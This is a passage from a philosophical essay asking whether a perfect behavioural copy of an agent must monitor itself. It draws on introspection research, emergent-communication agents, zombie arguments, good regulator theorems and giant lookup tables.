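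Fleming and colleagues advise caution about the exact location because they had only seven prefrontal patients, whose lesions extended into neighbouring areas. They also admit that judging one's perception may be harder than judging one's memory, so damage to a single shared system could produce the same pattern. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, further complicate the claim that these areas matter for perception and not for memory. They found that monkeys need another part of the prefrontal cortex to monitor their memory. But the separation between doing a task and judging one's performance doesn't depend on the exact anatomy.

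Accurate confidence does not require direct access to the process behind an answer. A person might feel surer of a quick answer than of a slow one, and an observer who timed the answers could use the same cue. Fleming and colleagues mention response speed among the cues people may use, and suggest that a lesion could impair the use of some cues more than others. If people do rely on such cues, even a confidence rating is partly an interpretation of them.

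If only the choice of circle counts as output, a copy of a healthy participant could leave out whatever produces her confidence, unless her confidence also affects her later choices. If her confidence ratings also count, the copy must match them trial by trial. Copying a prefrontal patient is no easier. His ratings track his accuracy less closely, but the copy must still give each rating on the right trial, or match the ratings' probabilities if they are partly random.

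### What the copy has to repeat

A copy of the shopper must choose the right-most stockings as often as she does, give the reasons she would give, and deny that position affected the choice. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people who knew of such an effect would try to correct for it, and the effect would then disappear. So if the copy had accurate information about its own bias, that information could not be allowed to change its explanations or its choices.

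If the shopper's explanations are interpretations, the copy must at least carry all the information her interpreter uses, including her mistaken ideas about why people like things. She applies the same ideas to others, so the copy must misjudge her friends' purchases as she does. The copy must also learn as she does, so if a lecture on position effects changes how she explains her own choices and her friends', the same lecture must change the copy's explanations in the same way.

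Nichols and Stich's mechanism adds less to what a copy must contain. In their model, whether someone can say "I believe that Socrates was an Athenian" depends on whether she has the belief. A copy that keeps track of everything she believes can work out that sentence when asked, without storing a second belief about the first. The copy needs more only if her mechanism sometimes fails or runs late, because it must then be silent or slow on the same occasions. To answer questions about why she did something, the copy needs her theory of minds whichever account is right.

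The copy does not need a separate part to do the interpreting, just as the logging copy has no part that keeps a running count. Some philosophers nevertheless argue that a copy cannot make the right self-reports without monitoring itself.

### Reported, unreported and idle monitoring

People do not always report their self-monitoring. The student may slow down and recheck a sum without telling anyone she has doubts, or may be unable to say so if a friend asks. Her monitoring then shows only in her hesitation and corrections.

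Two experiments that Nisbett and Wilson discuss may involve monitoring of this sort. Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides of snakes to people who feared them, while playing sounds that the participants took for their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up for slides that warned of an electric shock but not for the snakes. These participants later approached a live boa constrictor more closely than participants who knew the sounds were not heartbeats. In the other experiment, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to repeat a learning task with painful shocks. Those given a poor reason for repeating it learned better and showed weaker skin responses than those given a good one.

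People's answers did not show the same change in either experiment. The first group did not describe themselves as less afraid of snakes, and the second did not report significantly less pain. The usual explanation is that people had reassessed their own fear or pain, and that the new assessment affected their behaviour but not their reports. But if the only sign of an assessment is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, something simpler may have caused that behaviour, such as the steady sounds calming people down.

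A behavioural copy must reproduce the effects of unreported monitoring if those effects count as outputs. If the timing of messages counts, even a pen-pal copy of the student would have to pause and correct itself as she does. A copy that also had to match her skin responses would need to carry still more information.

Some monitoring has no effect on output after any possible input history, like the repairs in the agent that stores its count three times, and a behavioural copy can do without it. The student's silent checking of every sum does not meet this condition, even if she has never yet found a mistake, because after a different series of questions it would have made her cross out an answer.

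### Monitoring or mere sensitivity

A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but the thermometer can't detect and correct a wrong reading. Wu and Xiao (2026) use this example in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* to distinguish monitoring from mere sensitivity. They then test whether simple artificial agents can learn to monitor their own messages.

The agents are small neural networks that play a cooperative game in pairs. At the start of each ten-step episode, each agent receives a private state, one of three possible values, which it can see only at the first step. At every step, each agent must choose two actions, one that depends on its own state and one that depends on its partner's, so the agents need to communicate. An agent can send one of six tokens with no preset meaning, which carries a small penalty, or stay silent. Each pair develops its own code through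 trial and error, and the codes differ between pairs.

In the main version, each agent also receives an echo of its own last message, but 25% of the time a random token replaces the echoed one. After a corrupted echo, agents became more likely to send something at the next step. This alone would not show that they were checking their own messages, because they might have learned to react to any token on the extra input line.

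Wu and Xiao therefore trained control agents whose extra line carried their own message from a different episode. This kept the mixture of tokens and silences the same but made the line unrelated to what the agent had just sent. Other agents received only silence on the line. Another group received both players' messages in random order, with nothing to mark which was their own. Wu and Xiao then changed an agent's own token in its feedback and measured the effect on its probability of speaking at the next step.

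| Feedback during training | Trained pairs | Rise in probability of speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Echo of the agent's last message | 10 | 23.1 percentage points |
| Silence | 10 | about 0 |
| Agent's message from another episode | 10 | about 0 |
| Both agents' messages, unlabelled | 5 | 23.5 percentage points |

The control agents had learned the game, since they communicated about as well as the others, but they had also learned to ignore a line that carried nothing useful. In the condition without labels, changing the partner's token raised the probability of speaking by only 7 points, so the agents had largely learned to tell which message was theirs. Agents thus came to respond to feedback only when it was about their current message.

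The response also helped the partner, whose accuracy about the sender's state fell by 7.5 points when the researchers replaced the message after a mismatch with silence. Agents responded less as the episode went on and the partner had less need of a correction. In a variant where an agent's state could change partway through, the agent nearly always responded to a mismatch with the token for its new state instead of repeating the old one. In the original game, however, 39% of the tokens sent after a mismatch matched the echo, so agents often passed on the token they had received.

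Wu and Xiao's decoding result gives less support than it seems to for their claim that an agent compares the echo with what it meant to send. From the agent's internal state, they could decode the message it had selected with perfect accuracy, but the message actually transmitted only 75% of the time. However, the network computes that state before any corruption occurs, so the state could not have contained the corrupted token. A more informative result is that replacing the token during transmission raised speaking by 14.1 points, the same amount as corrupting only the echo.

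The experiment also shows that monitoring can easily seem to have no effect on behaviour. In two of the ten trained pairs, agents spoke after fewer than 2% of naturally corrupted messages, although their internal states registered the corruption. When the researchers forced a mismatch early in the episode, all ten pairs responded.

A thermostat compares a reading with a target and acts on the difference, so it passes the thermometer test too. Wu and Xiao exclude it because people choose its target, whereas their agents learned for themselves what each message should be. This criterion is awkward for copies. Suppose an engineer copies the numbers from a trained agent's network into a second agent. The second agent learned nothing, but it makes the same comparison by the same steps. If the first monitors itself, it is hard to see why the second does not. A better reason to exclude the thermostat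 is that it checks the temperature of a room, not its own performance.

By this standard, the error-counting agent is a rather poor self-monitor. It adds one to its count after every "wrong", even if the verdict was meant for somebody else, because it has no record of its own answers to compare with the verdict. Its count tracks its performance only while the people around it send the right verdicts. A false echo can mislead Wu and Xiao's agents, but their response to a token depends on what they have just sent.

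The echo is an input, so a perfect behavioural copy of one of these agents must respond to mismatches as the original does. The same echoed token must make the copy more likely to speak after one message than after another. The copy must therefore retain enough information about its last message until the echo arrives. It could keep the message itself or, like the logging copy, work it out from a complete record.

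## Two arguments that a perfect copy must monitor itself

A copy of one of Wu and Xiao's agents has to respond to corrupted echoes exactly when the original would. It may seem that the copy must therefore check its own messages, whatever its internal workings, because it could hardly respond correctly otherwise. Two arguments extend this reasoning to all perfect copies, one based on what a system reports about itself and the other on how well it copes with its circumstances.

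### The argument from self-report

The first argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The original's behaviour includes reports about its own states.
2. Those reports depend on the original's self-monitoring.
3. The copy gives the same reports after every possible history of inputs.
4. Therefore, the copy monitors itself.

The first premise is true of the error-counting agent and of most people. It is false of an animal that monitors itself but cannot report the results, though the argument could then start from other effects of monitoring, such as pauses and corrections. The third premise is true by the definition of a perfect copy.

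We can test the second premise by interfering with the monitor. If we fix the agent's count at 0, it will answer "sure" however many times it hears "wrong", so its answers depend on the count. Human reports vary more in how far they depend on self-monitoring. Evidence from the patients with prefrontal lesions suggests that confidence ratings depend on something besides the judgement itself, but the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings were probably guessing at their reasons. The argument must therefore start from reports that self-monitoring produces.

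Even with such reports, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises that self-monitoring causes the reports in the original and that the copy gives the same reports. We also need to assume that the same reports must have the same kind of cause, which is the weakest step. The best-known argument that might support this assumption comes from the debate about zombies.

### The anti-zombie argument

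Some philosophers who think zombies are possible also hold that consciousness has no effect on the physical world, a view called epiphenomenalism. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks this combination in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). He points out that people who attend to their own awareness can think "I am aware that I am aware" and then say it aloud. Saying it moves their lips, so their awareness seems to have had a physical effect.

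He then traces a philosopher's typed sentence about consciousness back through the muscles, the nerves and the motor cortex to the inner speech that came before it. A zombie twin is physically identical to the philosopher, so the twin has every physical cause in this chain. If consciousness is one of those causes, the twin is conscious and is not a zombie. If consciousness is a non-physical cause, removing it would change what the twin types. The only remaining option is that consciousness plays no part in the chain. In that case, philosophers write about consciousness for reasons unrelated to it, and what they write is true only by coincidence.

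Chalmers accepts this last option. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he says that his zombie twin would write the same chapters about consciousness, and that whatever explains the twin's claims also explains his own. He finds this "delightful and disturbing" but not obviously fatal to his view. He says that the experience itself, which the twin lacks, justifies his belief that he is conscious. Yudkowsky replies that the physical Chalmers typed this defence too, and would have typed it without any experience. Yudkowsky judges epiphenomenalism less probable than either the view that consciousness is physical or the view that it is non-physical but acts on the brain, since both avoid the coincidence. He grants that this is no substitute for finding the mistake in Chalmers's reasoning.

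In his essay *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, the blogger Scott Alexander questions whether talk about experience has to come from experience. He imagines beings who lack experience but otherwise have human abilities, without assuming that they talk about experience. Like people, they can report only some of their mental processing. For example, they may read "Paris in the the springtime" and report only one "the".

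Suppose one of these beings sees a rose and someone asks how it knows that the rose is red. It can't describe its photoreceptors, because it may not know any biology. It also won't say that its mouth simply moved, because it can distinguish speech from a spasm. It can draw the rose accurately, so the part of it that produces reports must receive a detailed spatial image. The colours in that image can't arrive as lists of numbers, because the being couldn't decode thousands of them in a tenth of a second. Alexander concludes that it would describe an immediate, irreducible sense of each colour, much as people do. He isn't sure which theory of consciousness this favours.

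If Alexander is right, the argument from self-report works better for self-monitoring than for consciousness. His explanation doesn't appeal to experience, but it does rely on a part of the system that can access and report some of the system's states. A behavioural copy's reports would have to reflect the same limits on access, so even if the copy registered both occurrences of "the", it would have to report only one.

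The dispute with Chalmers matters little for error-counting, because a zombie's brain also counts errors. The part of Yudkowsky's argument that still applies is its method, which is to find what causes a report and then ask whether the duplicate has that cause. A physically identical twin always does, but a behavioural copy may not, since it is certain to share only the original's outputs.

Yudkowsky recognised the difference. He considers an AI that takes in a thousand people's conversations about consciousness and produces similar talk, and he calls the result a recorded imitation of someone else. In *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* (2008), he denies equating consciousness with talking about it. He claims that whatever the word refers to is, among other things, what causes humans to talk about consciousness. So he doesn't endorse the simple argument from self-report, although his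 essays are its natural source.

In the second essay, Yudkowsky considers which physical changes could remove a person's consciousness. If someone flips a one-gram switch ten metres away, its gravity accelerates the particles in your brain by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second squared. Random thermal motion disturbs them far more. Yudkowsky argues that you would go on talking about consciousness for almost exactly the same reasons, so you shouldn't expect the switch to make you unconscious.

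A similar test applies to changes in a self-monitor. If we replace the error-counting agent's relays with wooden levers, a running count is still the reason for each answer. The logging copy is harder to judge. Yudkowsky ends his essay with an imagined conversation about replacing neurons, in which one speaker distinguishes having the same cause from talking "for the same generalized reason". Described generally, the agent and the logging copy both say "unsure" because the verdicts have gone badly. Described in more detail, the agent says it because its count is 2 or 3, while the copy says it because it has just worked through a list. The principle doesn't specify how much detail to include, so it can't settle whether the logging copy monitors itself.

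### Kidneys and dialysis machines

In an online discussion of these ideas, one commenter pointed out that a dialysis machine does a kidney's work without nephrons, the tiny units that filter blood in a kidney, but this doesn't mean that nephrons do nothing in kidneys. Similarly, the running count can produce the original agent's answers even though the logging copy produces the same answers without one. All three premises of the argument from self-report would then be true and its conclusion false.

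Another participant answered that engineers build dialysis machines specifically to replace kidneys. If someone copied a kidney cell by cell but left out one type of cell, and the copy still worked, we should doubt that those cells had done anything in the original. An exact match without a shared cause would need explaining.

This answer rightly excludes luck. A device that replied "sure" or "unsure" by tossing a coin would have less than one chance in a million of agreeing with the agent on all 20 of 20 questions, as a perfect copy must. But a monitor inside the copy is not the only possible explanation of the match. The engineer who designed the logging copy knew the agent's rule and found another way to get the same answers. Her knowledge and the list that the copy keeps together explain the match. A lookup table is a more extreme case, and Yudkowsky's reply to it also appeals to the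 process that produced the table.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that a system's origin matters when we judge whether it is conscious. They say that if we met aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways, we should assume they were conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. But they do not extend this assumption to systems that people have designed to mimic superficial features associated with consciousness.

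The contrast seems to apply at least as well to self-monitoring. If aliens said when they were unsure, and their doubts usually proved justified, self-monitoring would be a good explanation, since nobody had built them to sound like us. The accuracy of a behavioural copy's reports could instead be explained by its designer's knowledge of the original. Once we know that a copy is exact, we can't learn how it works from its self-reports. It must still carry the information that the original's reports depend on, because a perfect copy matches much more than superficial features.

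The analogy also partly supports the argument from self-report. A dialysis machine has no nephrons, but it filters blood through an artificial membrane. If "self-monitoring" names a job, as "filtering" does, then arguably any copy that gets the reports right is doing that job. But a copy can do without self-monitoring if the term names a mechanism, as "nephron" does. Kidneys also filter continuously, while most dialysis patients have sessions of a few hours several times a week. The agent and the logging copy differ in the same way, and their matching behaviour doesn't settle whether doing the job occasionally is enough.

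### The good regulator theorem

The second argument's premise is that a system must have an internal model of changing circumstances to deal well with them. The student does well at arithmetic partly because she allows for her own mistakes. On this argument, she must therefore have a model of herself, and so must a copy that does equally well.

The usual support for the first step is a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a regulator whose action combines with the state of a system to determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this by the entropy

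H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

For example, suppose a room is either cold or hot, and a regulator can heat or cool it. Heating a cold room or cooling a hot one makes it comfortable. Cooling a cold room makes it freezing, and heating a hot one makes it stifling. The only way to get the same outcome every time is to heat the room when it is cold and cool it when it is hot.

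The proof of the theorem concerns regulators that sometimes act at random. Suppose a regulator takes either of two actions in the same state, and the actions lead to different outcomes. It isn't optimal, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only among actions that lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. The simplest optimal regulator takes one definite action in each state, so its action is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, and they conclude that the brain must model its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

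They acknowledge one exception. A regulator with two equally good heaters might choose between them at random, so its action would not be a function of the room's state. The regulator would be optimal but, in their words, "unnecessarily complex".

Critics have found larger gaps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that Conant and Ashby's function can be constant. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would then count as a model of all of them. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof assumes that the regulator receives the exact state of the system, so a regulator that repeated its input would also count as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge.

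Wentworth's main objection is that the theorem proves only that an optimal regulator without needless randomness acts exactly as it would if it first reconstructed the system's state and then chose an action. It doesn't follow that the regulator reconstructs the state. Similarly, the logging copy answers exactly as it would if it kept a running count, without keeping one.

Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding memory. The regulator receives some information about the system, stores part of it, and later receives more information that determines which decision it faces. Four conditions together force it to store a model:

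- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so it has to remember the earlier part.
- Memory is costly, so it stores as little as it can.
- The later information can pose enough different problems that any two different conclusions about the system would call for different decisions in at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the memory must correspond exactly to the probabilities that the first information gives to the system's possible states. It has to distinguish any two sets of evidence that support different probabilities, because some later problem requires different decisions for them. Distinguishing sets that support the same probabilities would waste memory. The reasoning resembles the proof that a minimal machine keeps only the differences between histories that could affect its later outputs.

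The definition of a perfect copy doesn't limit memory, so the logging copy can store every verdict, far more than it needs. If we allowed a copy of the error-counting agent only four states, the minimum, it would have to keep a running count in some form. A memory limit can therefore exclude a copy that reconstructs the count only when someone asks, even though that copy's reports match the agent's.

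Other work tries to show only that a good regulator probably resembles its world. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) treats the world and the regulator as two programs. The information they share is the number of bits by which knowing one shortens the shortest description of the other. A good regulator makes the world's output simpler than it would be with the regulator switched off, shortening the output's shortest description by Δ bits. If shorter programs are more probable to begin with, the probability that the world and the regulator share Δ − *k* bits or fewer is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ. As regulation improves, it therefore becomes exponentially less likely that they share only a little information.

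This mathematical argument resembles the reply about dialysis machines, because both treat success without shared structure as an unlikely coincidence. Both also have the same limit, since shared information need not take the form of a working replica, as Ruffini stresses. He compares his result with a stricter one from engineering, the internal model principle. For linear systems, a controller that reliably cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. No equally general result is available for nonlinear systems.

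### Reading a model from behaviour

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that pursue many goals. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. An action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

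An observer can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door. The observer gives the agent the goal of getting either at most 30 openings in 100 presses or more than 30, and the agent's first action must commit it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent chooses the more likely one. By repeating this with other thresholds, the observer can find where the choice changes and use that point to estimate the probability that a press opens the door.

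If the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the probability is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle 51 sub-goals and at most 0.01 when it can handle 5,001. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need a model. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

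They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. Even so, the average error of the recovered model was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The paper's title says that general agents contain world models, but its method uses only the agent's policy, meaning the action the agent would take for each history and goal. A perfect copy has the same policy, so an observer would recover the same model from it, however the copy worked. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A stronger claim about what the agent contains would need evidence about its internal workings.

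### Having a model and being interpretable as having one

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that an observer plays a part in attributing models. They consider a deterministic agent and environment that affect each other step by step. The observer chooses a "good set" of combined states for the agent to stay in. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of combined states that the pair will never leave once in it.

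This definition already lets the observer attribute beliefs. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C, and within that range the heater is on only when the room is between 19°C and 22°C. The observer can treat the state "heater on" as a belief that the temperature is in the lower range. In general, each state of the agent represents the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with it in the chosen group.

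These beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who knows that the environment is in one of several states, and who sees the agent's action and a sensor reading, can work out which states might come next. The belief attached to the agent's new state will include all of them, because the pair never leaves the group. It may also include others, which amounts to forgetting some information. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way as keeping its goal satisfied.

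The result covers every good regulator because a system needs very little to count as having a model. Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can say that the doorstop always believes the world is in one of the acceptable states, and this belief is true as long as the door stays open. But there is little point in attributing a belief that never changes. A detective's beliefs change as she finds clues and rules out suspects, so we learn something about her by attributing beliefs to her. Virgo and colleagues regard the patterns that permit an interpretation as real features of the system. But the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and which group of states to consider, and a different observer might attribute different beliefs.

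Saying that a system contains a model claims more than this. It implies that some part or state of the system carries the information and that other processes depend on it, so changing that part would change the system's behaviour predictably. The results so far differ in how close they come to showing this, and in what they imply for an exact copy of a successful agent.

| Result | What counts as a model | Does an exact copy have it? |
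|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Actions are a function of the system's state | Yes, because it takes the same actions |
| Wentworth | The memory corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's states | Only if it also stores no more than it needs |
| Ruffini | The regulator and the world share information | Probably, because it regulates equally well |
| Richens and colleagues | The policy reveals the environment's probabilities | Yes, because it has the same policy |
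| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can attribute beliefs that change consistently | Yes, if the goal concerns only the environment |

Only Wentworth's theorem directly constrains what the system stores, and it does this by adding a condition that a perfect copy need not meet. Under the other arguments, the copy counts as having a model because they define a model by behaviour or by what behaviour makes likely.

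All five also concern models of something other than the regulator, even when a system regulates itself. An animal that keeps its own body temperature steady is a good regulator in Virgo and colleagues' sense, but the beliefs their theorem attributes to it are about its surroundings. So even if competence requires a model, a further argument has to show that the model must include the agent.

### When the agent is part of what it must model

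A theorem about memory comes closest to supplying that argument. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face one of several hidden conditions and must work out from experience which one they face. Suppose two conditions look the same at some point but require different actions. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually be in a different memory state in each at that point, because the same memory, observation and goal would produce the same choice.

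They also calculate how different the memories must be. In a simple case, the agent is certain to reach the critical point, a wrong action there reduces the reward by 1 unit, and delay makes no difference. If the agent's total reward is within 0.05 of the maximum in each condition, the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second theorem, they show that if the memory is also good enough to predict the agent's success at certain test goals, it contains enough information to predict approximately what each action will do next.

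Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small simulated maze called ForkWorld. The agent follows a corridor to a fork and must reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. It knows which arm to take, but in half the conditions the actions "up" and "down" have swapped effects. Nothing in the corridor shows whether the effects are swapped, so the agent has to try one of the actions and remember what happened.

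| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy in decoding the hidden condition on later visits to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Memory of recent steps and actions | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions and its previous actions | 78% | 100% |

The researchers could not decode the condition from any of these agents better than chance on the first visit. An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always choosing the same action at the fork, but the trained agent often hesitated there or turned back. A similar agent given the hidden condition as an input succeeded every time.

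ForkWorld illustrates the first theorem but doesn't strictly meet its requirements. The theorem compares an agent with one that already knows the condition and so makes the right choice on its first visit. No agent in the maze can know the condition in time, so none can come as close to the best score as the theorem requires. The results do show that memory becomes informative once the agent has had a chance to learn, and that agents with such memory do better.

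The hidden fact in ForkWorld is about what the agent's own actions do. Yamin and colleagues treat it as a fact about the environment, but the cause could also be two crossed wires in the agent's body, and the mathematics would be the same. If the wires are part of the agent, a competent agent must remember something about itself.

This suggests that competence requires information about oneself when a fact about oneself meets four conditions. The fact must vary, because a designer could build a permanent feature into the agent's rules, as the end of the wire sets the lowest count for a sliding bead. Present inputs must not reveal it, or the agent could respond to them without remembering anything. Past inputs must give some evidence of it, and it must affect which action is best. The student's reliability meets all four conditions. The same sum may call for a second check on a day when she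 is making slips but not on a day when she is working well, and her recent mistakes help her tell which kind of day it is.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues can also cover facts about the agent if we count them as part of the environment. If the state includes a robot's battery level and the robot is general enough, we can work out from its policy how its actions drain the battery. But the theorem assumes that the robot can see the level, so it doesn't show that the robot must keep track of it internally. Nor does it show that the robot must model how it makes decisions. The recovered probabilities describe what would happen if the robot took a given action, not which action it would choose. An agent would need a model of its own choices only if its best action now depended on what it would choose later. For instance, the student may have to decide whether to leave her revision until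 Sunday, knowing that she may not do it then.

A behavioural copy faces a different task from the original. Suppose the student becomes less accurate after three hours of work and starts checking more often. Her copy runs on circuits that don't tire. To match her, it must work out how tired she would be after the same afternoon, make the slips she would make and check its answers when she would. Since the copy makes these slips itself, a record of them is a record of its own performance. But when it keeps track of her tiredness, it is modelling her and not itself. If it instead checked its work according to how reliable its circuits were, it might do better at arithmetic, but it would no longer be a copy. It has to track her tiredness to match her, even if her habit of checking makes her results worse.

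## Copies without inner monitoring: lookup tables and unfolded networks

The student's copy has to keep track of how tired she would be, but its builders could do that work in advance. They could work out what she would say after every possible afternoon and write it all down, so that the copy only has to look up the right entry. It would hesitate, apologise for slips and express doubt whenever she would, though nothing inside it checks its work. Alternatively, the builders could keep the checking but remove the feedback loops, so that no part of the copy works on its own earlier results. Philosophers and scientists have used both constructions to argue against theories of intelligence and consciousness.

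### Block's string-searching machine

Block described a machine of the first kind for hour-long typed conversations. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in that time. A large team of programmers keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the stored strings that begin with it and prints that string's second sentence. When the questioner responds, the machine picks a string that begins with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth. In another version, the programmers arrange the replies as a tree that branches with each thing the questioner might say, to avoid storing the same opening many times.

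Block suggests that the programmers could answer as his Aunt Bertha would. To copy her exactly, they would need a psychological or physiological theory that predicted what she would say at each point. If Aunt Bertha would realise halfway through that she had misread a question, the machine prints her apology, although no part of it has noticed a mistake.

According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who holds his own against two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from, because all it does is search a list. Block thinks Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could be intelligent, so his example rules out one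 kind of process and leaves many others possible. He doesn't say which processes intelligence requires.

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. He concludes that the example supports a form of behaviourism. His argument may work against the machine as Block first describes it, which only has to produce sensible replies. It is harder to apply to an exact copy of Aunt Bertha, since any fault in the machine's conversation would also be a fault in hers.

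The machine runs out of replies after an hour. Block answers that the programmers can prepare for a test of any given length, and that people can't go on forever either. He also argues that limiting the senses to finitely many different inputs need not reduce intelligence. A finite table can cover every possible history of a mortal original with such senses. The error-counting agent has no maximum lifespan, so an exact table for it would have to be infinite, or somebody would have to keep adding to it.

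### A table for the error-counting agent

We could build a table for the agent if the conversation were short. With three possible inputs at each step, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories of exactly 20 inputs. The agent speaks only when someone asks how sure it is, so the table can leave out every history that ends in a verdict. That leaves about 1.7 billion entries for conversations of up to 20 inputs, with one bit each to record "sure" or "unsure".

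| Maximum number of inputs | Entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29,524 | 3.7 kilobytes |
| 20 | 1.7 billion | 218 megabytes |
| 40 | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 760 petabytes |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁴⁶ bytes |

The agent itself needs two bits of memory, however long the conversation.

A device that uses the table must also record the inputs so far, or at least its current place in the table. Otherwise it would always give the same answer to "how sure are you?". This record satisfies the minimal-machine theorem because it distinguishes all the histories that the agent distinguishes. It contains all the information in the count, but the device never calculates the count, whereas the logging copy does so when someone asks.

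In the essay *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky gives the size of a giant lookup table, or GLUT, for ordinary speech. He imagines a conversation of 20 remarks, each with ten words from Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. The conversation has 200 words, so there are 850²⁰⁰, or about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵, possibilities, counting every possible remark by both speakers. A copy with one fixed reply at each point needs entries only for what the questioner might say, which reduces the number to 850¹⁰⁰, or about 8.7 × 10²⁹². By comparison, a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸⁰.

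### Monitoring done in advance

Yudkowsky sets aside the size problem and asks how anyone got the right table. The obvious method is to simulate a person's brain on every possible input and record the outputs. He says a conscious process then produced the table's remarks about consciousness, and the table passes them on as a mobile phone passes on a caller's voice. If someone instead generated every possible table and selected the right one, the selection must have depended on what a person would say, and Yudkowsky thinks the selecting process was probably conscious. If a philosopher stipulates that someone drew the right table by pure chance, he says the match comes from the philosopher, who chose that table for the story. He thinks a table that really arose by chance would not be conscious.

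Block also compares his machine to a two-way radio, but notes that the person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering it. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began, and no signal from the questioner reaches them.

Whoever filled in the table for the error-counting agent probably applied the agent's rule to billions of imaginary histories, so a running count once existed, but it counted only imaginary verdicts. When a real person says "wrong" to the device, no count changes anywhere. Yudkowsky fills the gap in the argument from self-report by explaining why the table's self-reports match the agent's, but his explanation does not show that the copy contains a monitor.

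Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the table itself. He imagines replacing someone's brain with a computer that runs a huge workbook of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of the person's senses, the bodily response to produce and the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, the same input would always produce the same response, so the person could never learn.

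Pelczar argues that this system would have the same beliefs, desires and intelligence as the original brain, because these are input-output properties. One of his arguments starts from the claim that natural selection favoured brains mainly for the behaviour they produced, and that their internal wiring mattered mainly because it affected that behaviour. He adds that selection also favoured brains mainly for their cognitive abilities, and concludes that these abilities are the properties that determine how a brain turns inputs into outputs.

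The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that because someone wrote the whole table in advance, its earlier states do not shape its later ones in the way that a person's earlier thoughts shape later thoughts. Pelczar replies that which sheet is open depends on which sheets the computer opened before and what inputs it received. He adds that writing the responses in advance makes no difference, because he would still have a mind even if a demon had listed all his brain's possible responses before he was born.

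This is a good reply as far as information is concerned. In a workbook for the error-counting agent, the number of the open sheet changes with the verdicts and determines the next answer. But Pelczar admits that someone could accept his account of evolution and still say that cognition depends partly on how the brain produces behaviour, and he asks for a good reason to say so. Self-monitoring provides one, because the term describes something a system does with information about itself while it is working. Natural selection may have favoured animals that checked their work because they made fewer mistakes, but it doesn't follow that anything that makes equally few mistakes is checking its work.

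### Tables too big to build

Several other replies, unlike those so far, depend on whether anyone could build the table. The computer scientist Hector Levesque imagined a book for adding up twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed the answer for every possible combination of numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so any real book that gave the right answers would have to contain a method of adding. Stuart Shieber argued similarly that a machine with enough memorised conversations to pass a long Turing test could not fit in the universe.

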